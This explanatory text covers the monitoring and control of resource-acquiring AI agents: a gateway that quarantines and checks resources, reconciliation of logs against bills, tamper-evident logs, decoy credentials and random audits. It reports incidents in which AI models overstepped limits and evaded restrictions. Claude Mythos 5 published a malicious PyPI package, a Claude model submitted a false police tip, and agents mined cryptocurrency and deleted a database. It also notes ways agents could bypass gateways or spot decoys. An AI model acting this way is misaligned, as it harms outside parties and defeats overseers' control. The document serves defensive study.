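The last row comes from *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*. Decades later, Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrected mistakes in the 1976 work. One mistake was the assumption, in the proof about commands that make a single change, that deletions never matter. The corrected proof reaches the same conclusion. Tripunitara and Li also showed that safety remains undecidable under several other definitions, including the one closest to the question about O'Hara, which is whether one particular subject can gain a right to one particular object.

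A ban on creating anything would make little sense for an agent that acquires resources, since it is often trying to get new accounts, servers and workers. Real computers have limited memory, so a program could in principle check every possibility, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this does not make the question easy to answer.

Zhu and Wang's system checks each new resource before the agent can use it, instead of predicting where a series of purchases might lead. It handles only kinds of acquisition that someone has described in advance, with rules that a program can always finish checking, and refuses all others. With these restrictions, it can guarantee that no sequence of permitted steps ever breaks the rules.

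### From proposal to activation

Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps. For robot 17's server, they would work like this:

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The robot asks for one server for route planning | The gateway, using the company's signed grant | A current grant that covers the provider and purpose |
| Reserve | A ledger sets aside €0.90 | The budget service | Proof of the reservation |
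| Dispatch | The gateway sends the order | The gateway | The same order and a grant that is still valid |
| Quarantine | The server arrives, but the robot gets no access | The gateway | A provider's receipt that matches the order |
| Resolve | A program works out what the server and its key can do | A resolver written for that provider | The provider's authenticated record of roles, networks and other settings |
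| Activate | The robot gets access, or the server stays in quarantine | An activation monitor | The resolved rights, the current rules and everything else already active |

The robot decides only what to request. Nothing its language model writes counts as evidence, so the robot cannot get a server activated by describing it as harmless. Quarantine here applies to the resource, unlike in the budget ledger, where it applied to money whose status was uncertain.

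If the provider's record does not show whether the key can be copied, the resolver must assume that it can. If the record omits a setting that the rules depend on and there is no worst-case value to assume, the server stays in quarantine. The resolver cannot fill these gaps from the order in the robot's request, because the provider may have supplied something different.

In robot 17's case, the resolver finds that the key opens both the rented server and the address storage. The grant permits a key for "opening the rented server only", so the monitor refuses. The company can then have the key narrowed and resolve it again, but it has already paid €0.90 for a server that the robot cannot use, and charges continue if the server runs while the company waits. If the provider guaranteed an upper limit on what a server can do, the gateway could avoid this waste by refusing the order before paying.

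If the monitor accepts the server, it prepares a single-use permit. It repeats the checks at activation, since someone may have changed the server's role in between. The robot gets a capability that works only through the gateway, never the real key, and the gateway issues a separate single-use permit for each protected action. When an administrator widens "route-planning" at noon, the server's resolved rights are out of date, so the gateway stops accepting the old capability until the resolver and the monitor have examined the server again.

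The system records payment, delivery and the authority to use the resource separately. A server can be paid for and delivered but not active, or refunded and still active. A refund changes only the payment record, so the old credential counts toward the limit of one until the provider confirms that it no longer works or the service that accepts it has permanently blocked it. Deleting the agent's own copy is not enough, because another copy may exist.

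A resource that arrives late also goes into quarantine. For example, if the connection drops after the robot orders a server and the server appears an hour later, an earlier permit does not activate it.

### Rules about combinations

Some permissions are dangerous only when combined, so Muruaga's gateway keeps a list of forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and publish on the internet can leak all of those records. The courier company may therefore want a rule that lets an agent read secrets or publish, but not both.

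A list of allowed permissions cannot express this. "Read secrets" has to be on the list because some agents need it, and so does "publish". A program that checks each new permission against the list will approve both. Zhu and Wang instead apply the rule to the whole set that would be active after the next activation:

| Active permissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Read secrets | Yes |
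| Publish | Yes |
| Read secrets and publish | No |

The monitor denies whichever permission the agent requests second. The same method handles the free workers, because the monitor counts the proposed worker along with those already active.

Every rule must satisfy a condition called downward closure. If Φ is the rule and *H*₁ is the same as *H*₂ or a reduced version of it, with fewer or narrower permissions, then

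Φ(*H*₂) is true ⟹ Φ(*H*₁) is true

Removing permissions from a permitted set can therefore never cause a violation, so the company can withdraw a server or credential at any time without first checking what remains. This property also excludes rules such as "the robot must always have a backup server", which belong in a separate list of what the task needs.

An agent could still try to evade a limit by spreading its acquisitions over several grants. In the budget ledger, two grants issued by mistake each had their own total. Here, the monitor adds up everything active under grants from the same issuer, for the same ultimate controller and under the same version of the rules. If the limit is one worker and one is already active under a morning grant, a second grant issued at noon does not allow another worker.

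The company also has to decide whose permissions to combine. If it applies the rule to each robot separately, robot 12 can read the addresses and send them to robot 17, which publishes them. Applying the rule to the whole fleet prevents this, but may also stop robot 17 from posting a harmless delivery notice while robot 12 is reading addresses. As with Muruaga's list, someone has to think of each dangerous combination beforehand.

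### Forty unsafe cases and twelve containers

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 60 main cases covering five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas for online services, computing environments, credentials and new agents. Each kind had four benign cases and eight unsafe ones. The unsafe cases included a delivered resource more powerful than the one ordered, an order split among several names, a second purchase made with refunded credit, and rules that changed between a check and the action it permitted.

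The system accepted all 20 benign cases and refused all 40 unsafe ones, stopping 25 at activation, 5 during delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checking program reached the same decision in all 60 cases and detected all 89 deliberate alterations to the records.

Zhu and Wang also tried six simpler checks, including one based only on the price and one based only on the mandate. Each accepted all 60 cases, 40 of which were unsafe. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to produce this outcome, so the result demonstrates the argument about identical records but does not measure how often real payment or cloud systems fail.

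A further test used containers, which are isolated environments for running programs on a computer. Its 18 cases began with calls from parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI:

| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | The gateway created and started a container, and the program finished |
| Unregistered tool, missing information or altered request | 6 | The gateway refused before creating a container |
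| Missing permit, changed action, outdated rules or changed container settings | 8 | The gateway created a container but did not start it |
| Second use of a single-use permission | 2 | The gateway allowed the first start and refused the second |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. The test shows that the steps can work together with real software on one machine. But Zhu and Wang fixed all the calls beforehand instead of letting an AI model choose them, and the test involved no cloud provider or working credential.

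Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median time for a complete case in the main test was about two milliseconds on an Apple M4 Max processor. That time excludes saving the records permanently and waiting for the provider, which would probably take much longer.

The perfect scores should be read with some caution, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the rules and the expected answers. They also work at Accentrust, a company that maintains a specification for controlling agents' access to tools, which they wrote with three other researchers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*). The tests are good evidence that the program follows its own rules. A much better test of whether those rules cover what agents encounter would be to have outsiders try to get a forbidden resource past the program, preferably at a real provider.

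### What has to be true outside the gateway

The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, the broadest of which is that every acquisition, delivery and use passes through the gateway. Agents can bypass a gateway in many ways. Zhu and Wang's adapters for the two coding agents do not cover general command-line access or direct network connections, yet coding agents do much of their work on the command line. ROME's cryptocurrency mining and the deletion of PocketOS's database would both have bypassed this gateway unless the operator had also blocked those routes.

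Some providers deliver resources in a way that makes quarantine impossible. If a service displays a new access key on a web page the agent is reading, the agent has the key before anyone can resolve it. The company would have to use a different provider, or put another gateway in front of the service so that the key is useless by itself.

The guarantee also requires providers to report truthfully and in enough detail what they have delivered. Zhu and Wang checked 32 extracts from public sources, including the specifications of AP2 and the Model Context Protocol, for 39 pieces of information that activation needs. Of the 1,248 possible matches, 1,230 were missing. Most of the missing information would have to come from the providers or from the company's own records. A large cloud provider can report a server's role and network settings, but a small data service may have no way to report what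 its keys give access to, and the gateway would then refuse all of them.

Recognizing aliases is probably the hardest requirement for free services. If the gateway opens every account itself, it can record that the four workers belong to the same agent. If the agent signs up directly with four email addresses, the provider may treat them as four unrelated customers, and the gateway may not detect any of the accounts. When the gateway detects an account but cannot identify who controls it, Zhu and Wang's system refuses to activate the account. This is cautious but would also block some legitimate accounts.

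Another assumption is that the final check and the action happen as one indivisible step, since otherwise the rules could change between them. An outside service would have to accept and cancel the single-use permit as part of carrying out the request, which ordinary services are not built to do. Even in the container test, the gateway's records and the container software were separate systems, so the test showed that the gateway made its check before it sent the start command but could not rule out a rule change after that.

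The courier company could get much of the benefit for the server with existing controls. It could allow robot 17 to pass only the "route-planning" role, restrict who may edit that role, and have a gateway read the server's actual settings before the robot can connect. These controls would not apply to a free mapping account that the robot opened by filling in a form on a website.

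## Detecting and auditing violations

No gateway can block a free account that robot 17 opens through an ordinary website, so the courier company has to detect it afterwards. The usual method is reconciliation, comparing independent records to find mismatches. Here the records are the grant (what the robot was allowed to take), the robot's log (what it did) and the provider's meter or bill (what it used).

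Reconciliation works only if the records come from different sources. If robot 17's language model writes both the log and the expense report, they will agree whether or not they are true. Ordinary software around the model should therefore write the log, and the company should get each bill directly from the provider. ROME's developers noticed its cryptocurrency mining because a firewall outside the agent's control raised alerts.

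### One day of robot 17's records

Suppose the company compares the records for one day, using the grant set out earlier:

| Time | Grant | Robot's log | Provider's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Up to 1 kWh per stop | 0.7 kWh stored, €0.40 | 0.8 kWh, €0.40 | Match, allowing for charging losses |
| 10:25 | Up to €2 per crossing | Toll, €1.20 | €1.20 | Match |
| 11:00 | One server, up to two hours and €2 | One hour, €0.90 | Three hours, €2.70 | Over the limit |
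| 15:05 | Up to €2 per crossing | No entry | Toll, €1.20 | Unexplained |
| 16:40 | Crossings only to reach a listed address | Toll, €1.20, for 14 Mill Lane | €1.20 | Address not on the list |
| 18:15 | Up to 1 kWh per stop | 0.5 kWh stored, €0.30 | No bill yet | Open |
| Total | €13.00 | €4.00 | €6.70 | |

According to the log, the robot shut the server down at noon, but the bill shows that the server ran until 14:00. The records establish a violation, but they don't show whether the shutdown request failed or something restarted the server.

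The company can check where the robot was at the time of the 15:05 toll. If it was on the bridge, the log is probably missing an entry. If it was across town, someone else may have used its payment credential.

At 16:40, all the amounts match. An auditor can detect the violation only by comparing the address in the log with the day's delivery list, and only if the robot recorded the true address.

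Comparing only the totals would miss most of this. The bill of €6.70 is about half of what the grant allows. The €2.70 gap between log and bill is also too small, because €0.30 for electricity that nobody has billed yet offsets part of the €1.80 for the server and the €1.20 for the unexplained toll. The company therefore has to compare the records line by line. It also has to leave recent entries open for a day or two, since cost data arrive late, especially from cloud services.

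### Violations that leave no mismatch

Some of the violations described earlier are easy to find this way, and others leave the company's records in perfect agreement:

| Violation | What the company's records show |
|---|---|
| Exceeding an amount | A bill or meter reading above the grant |
| Keeping a resource after the task ends | Charges that continue after the grant has ended |
| Using a credential meant for someone else | A use on robot 12's bill that robot 12's log lacks |
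| Passing permission on | A use on robot 17's bill that robot 17's log lacks |
| Using an allocated resource for another purpose | Often nothing, because the hours and the price are correct |
| Taking without the owner's consent | Nothing, unless the owner complains |
| Opening a free account | Nothing, because nobody sends a bill |

A free account can do more damage than an expensive purchase. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it used a free, disposable email service to open an account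 at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package that 15 systems installed. Reconciling payments would not have revealed the email address or the PyPI account, because both were free.

Other records can fill some of these gaps. The company could require robots to sign up for services with email addresses at its own domain, so that confirmations reach a mailbox it controls. It could also compare the websites a robot contacts with the providers in the grant. This would catch a sign-up with an outside email address, as long as the robot's traffic passes through the company's network.

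A robot's battery level may reveal stolen electricity. Suppose robot 17 leaves the depot with 1.0 kilowatt-hour, stores 1.2 during the day and drives 16 kilometers at 0.1 kilowatt-hours per kilometer. It should return with 0.6. If the depot's dock measures 0.8, then 0.2 kilowatt-hours are unexplained, and the robot may have used the bakery's outlet. One such gap proves little, because hills and heavy parcels also change how much energy a robot uses, but the same gap every Tuesday would justify an inspection at the bakery.

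### Logs that reveal tampering

Reconciliation also fails if someone can edit the log to match the bill. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits, though it does not prevent them.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. The logging software uses a hash function *H*, like the one that ties AP2's mandates to a checkout, to compute a code for each entry *e*ᵢ from that entry and the code before it:

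*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone changes the third entry of the day from one hour of server time to three, *h*₃ changes, and so does every later code. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all of them, so the company needs to send the latest code regularly to someone the robot can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor receives a code at 14:00, nobody can alter the morning's entries unnoticed, though an intruder who arrives at 14:50 can still rewrite the last 50 minutes.

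Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of linking in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). A company they founded later printed its codes in the *New York Times*, which made them public and unchangeable.

Checking one entry in a long chain means recomputing everything after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is faster. For a log with four entries it works like this:

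1. The software hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. It hashes them in pairs, so *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄).
3. It hashes the two results into a single root, *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), and sends this to the auditor.
4. To prove later that the third entry was in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor computes *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the one on file.

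For a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose falsely issued website certificates. The log's operator can show different versions to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare roots with each other.

Signed receipts add evidence from the other party to a transaction. If the bridge operator signs the amount, time and payment number, robot 17 can't invent a toll, and the operator can't later deny confirming it.

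| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with a code held elsewhere | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries before that code | That the entries were true when the software wrote them |
| Merkle tree, with a root held elsewhere | A particular entry was in the log | That the log includes every action |
| Signed receipt | Someone with the provider's key made the statement | That the meter was right, or that the purchase served its purpose |

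A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an action that was never recorded, because the omission leaves no gap in the log's chain of entries. The company can find such an action only in someone else's records, so it must still reconcile the log with those records.

An intact log can also contain a false explanation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted that this was why its models had attacked real targets. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun the model from points midway through the incident, with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor should therefore give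 a record of an agent's actions much more weight than the agent's stated reasons for them.

### Ten violations in a million actions

A company with many agents needs software to search its logs, and even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the courier company's fleet takes a million actions in a month, and 10 of them are violations. A detector flags 99% of violations and only 0.1% of permitted actions. The share of alarms that are real is

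(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9.9 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

A reviewer thus gets about 1,010 alarms, of which 10 are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes 84 hours. The reviewer will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them by the end of the second day.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because the detector already finds nearly all the violations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the total to about 110 alarms, 9% of them real. The company could also run the original alarms through a second check. If that check kept 99% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, the reviewer would get about 20 alarms, half of them real.

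Anthropic ran a two-stage search like this after finding the fourth incident. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The calculation for two checks assumes that they make different mistakes. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Another monitor reading the same text might make the same mistake. For robot 17, the provider's bill would be a better second check, because the robot's reasoning cannot affect it.

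### Keys that nobody should use

A decoy credential raises very few false alarms because it has no legitimate use. The courier company creates a cloud key that opens nothing, saves it in a shared folder under a name such as "backup-admin" and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. Whoever tries the key has almost certainly taken it without authorization.

Decoy credentials are a good way to detect agents that search for credentials, like the one that found a Railway token and deleted PocketOS's database. But a decoy raises an alarm only if the agent tries to use it. If a folder contains one real key and four decoys that look like it, an agent that tries one at random has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. Otherwise, it gets the real key and may never try a decoy.

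The company should put a different decoy key in each place so that an alarm also shows where the key came from. If only robot 17 can read a certain folder, an attempt to use the decoy stored there points to robot 17 or to someone who has broken into it. Because such alarms are rarely false, the company can respond automatically, for example by suspending the robot's real credentials until a person has investigated.

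False alarms can still occur when a security program tests every key it finds or a curious employee tries one. The alarm is also weak evidence of a violation if an engineer has told the agent to use whatever keys are on the machine, so the grant should forbid using keys that nobody has assigned to the agent.

An agent may also recognize a decoy. An AWS key's identifier encodes the account that issued it, so software with a list of accounts known for issuing decoys can spot a decoy key without trying it. Decoy keys from the company's own account are harder to recognize. Unused decoys are therefore weak evidence that no agent is looking for keys, and no evidence about overspending or free accounts.

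The same idea works for electricity. The company could install a metered outlet at its depot that no robot's grant covers, and investigate whenever the meter records any use.

### What a random sample can find

Detectors and decoys find only the kinds of violation that someone has thought of. In a random audit, a person examines a sample of actions in detail, whether or not anything looked suspicious. If a fraction *p* of all actions are violations, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

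1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance. Rarer violations require much larger samples:

| Violation rate | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 in a million actions | About 259,000 of the million |

If the 299 actions include no violation, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 violations in a million actions. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every violation in the sample. An auditor who notices only 80% of them needs to check 373 actions instead of 299 to be equally confident.

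Random audits can show that violations are not common, but they are likely to miss rare, serious ones. The four incidents at Anthropic involved seven test runs. If each run left one transcript among the 481 million, a random sample of 299 would have had about a 1 in 230,000 chance of including any of the seven. The courier company should check every large purchase and every new provider, and randomly sample the rest. The robots should not be able to predict which actions the company will sample.

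Auditors can also sample from the wrong population. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan left out other transcripts with access, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. These included the fourth incident, from January, which no sample of the original 141,000 could have revealed. The courier company should likewise draw some of its samples from providers' bills and network records, because a sample of the robot's log can't include actions missing from the log.

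### Anthropic's October report

Less severe violations took Anthropic longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. Each of them probably left a trace somewhere, but often with an organization that had no reason to look:

| What Claude did | Where a trace would probably be |
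|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server owner's logs |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The website's list of submissions |
| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | The data owner's records of requests and payments |
| Used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages | The tool's own log |

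Getting around a fee comes closest to the violations discussed here. In one case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying. The agency could in principle have detected this by comparing the queries it received with the payments it received. The courier company does the same reconciliation from the other side.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic found most of the cases. In July 2026, the company began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off. It then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed it. In these runs, it looked for severe incidents first and searched for milder ones only after finding none. This order was sensible, but it delayed the search for milder incidents.

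One of them occurred on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the police.

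CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip. Throughout that time, Anthropic had a transcript of the submission and the website had the submission itself. Each record was easy to overlook, because the transcript was one of a very large number and a spam filter had dismissed the tip.

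Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. It is also changing how it trains its models, because it attributes most of the behavior to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

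Blocking an action in advance is much better than finding it 81 days later. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but it already knew about those cases. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often Claude takes such actions. The review is continuing, with a larger set of transcripts and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude.

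### Who can see what

Anthropic could search for these actions because it had the transcripts. In most purchases by an agent, no single organization has all the records it would need:

| Who | What they usually see | What they usually don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The grant and the bill | Everything the agent did in between |
| Agent's provider | The instruction and the agent's actions | The other side's meter or delivery records |
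| Seller | The order and the payment | The instruction and the budget |
| Bank | The amount, the payee and the time | The instruction, and often the product |
| Owner who never agreed to anything | Their own meter or web log | Who controls the visitor |

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The agent may also get access to more of the shopper's bank account than the purchase requires. At the event the article covers, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. To apply such a rule, someone would first have to prove what the instructions were.

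PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks have asked for each transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment. AP2's mandates would supply part of this record, since they include the limits the user approved but not the conversation that led to them.

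A complete record would give a bank far more information about its customers than a card statement does. For example, the instruction "Buy a pregnancy test and have it delivered while my parents are out" includes details the bank doesn't need to process a $12 payment. Keeping more copies also creates more places from which the data can leak. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that banks already worry about shopping agents exposing card details.

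The bank could instead receive only a hash of the instruction. The agent's provider keeps the text, and the customer lets the bank see it in a dispute. The bank hashes the text and checks that the result matches the hash it received at the time of the purchase, so neither the customer nor the provider can substitute a different instruction.

However, short entries are easy to guess from their plain hashes. If a log entry contains only a toll's time and price, it has about 288,000 possible values, given 1,440 minutes in a day and perhaps 200 plausible prices. A computer can hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose that number only when it discloses the entry.

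This arrangement protects privacy but makes violations harder to detect. A bank that sees only a hash can settle a dispute after a customer complains, but it can't notice by itself that an agent has ignored an instruction. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for a family's shopping. A company that owns its agents can keep fuller records, although robot 17's log still contains other people's names and addresses.

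### Official guidance on identity and logs

There is still little official guidance on agents. The NIST draft on agent identity raises the question of how agents can log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the logs and nobody can secretly alter them, but it does not yet include an answer.

NIST's general catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is more specific. It applies to US federal agencies, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Each audit record should show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or systems involved. The catalog also includes controls for storing logs on a separate system, protecting them with cryptography, using decoys, and limiting the personal data in audit records. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalog to AI, with separate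 versions for single agents and groups of agents.

Robot 17 needs its own credentials to meet the requirement to record identity. If robots 12 and 17 share a key, the bridge operator cannot tell from its records which of them crossed at 15:05. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying its permissions to a person, department or supervising agent. NIST's basic list does not include the grant under which an agent acted, so the courier company should add a grant number to every entry. Otherwise, a reviewer has to guess which permission each purchase relied on.

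The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and organizations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so many shopping agents would fall outside the category. Six months may also be too short. In August, Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had those transcripts.

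EU data protection law, however, allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. The courier company could delete customers' names and addresses after a few weeks and keep the amounts, times, grant numbers and hashes for several years. It could then still reconcile an old bill, but it could no longer check whether 14 Mill Lane had been on the delivery list.
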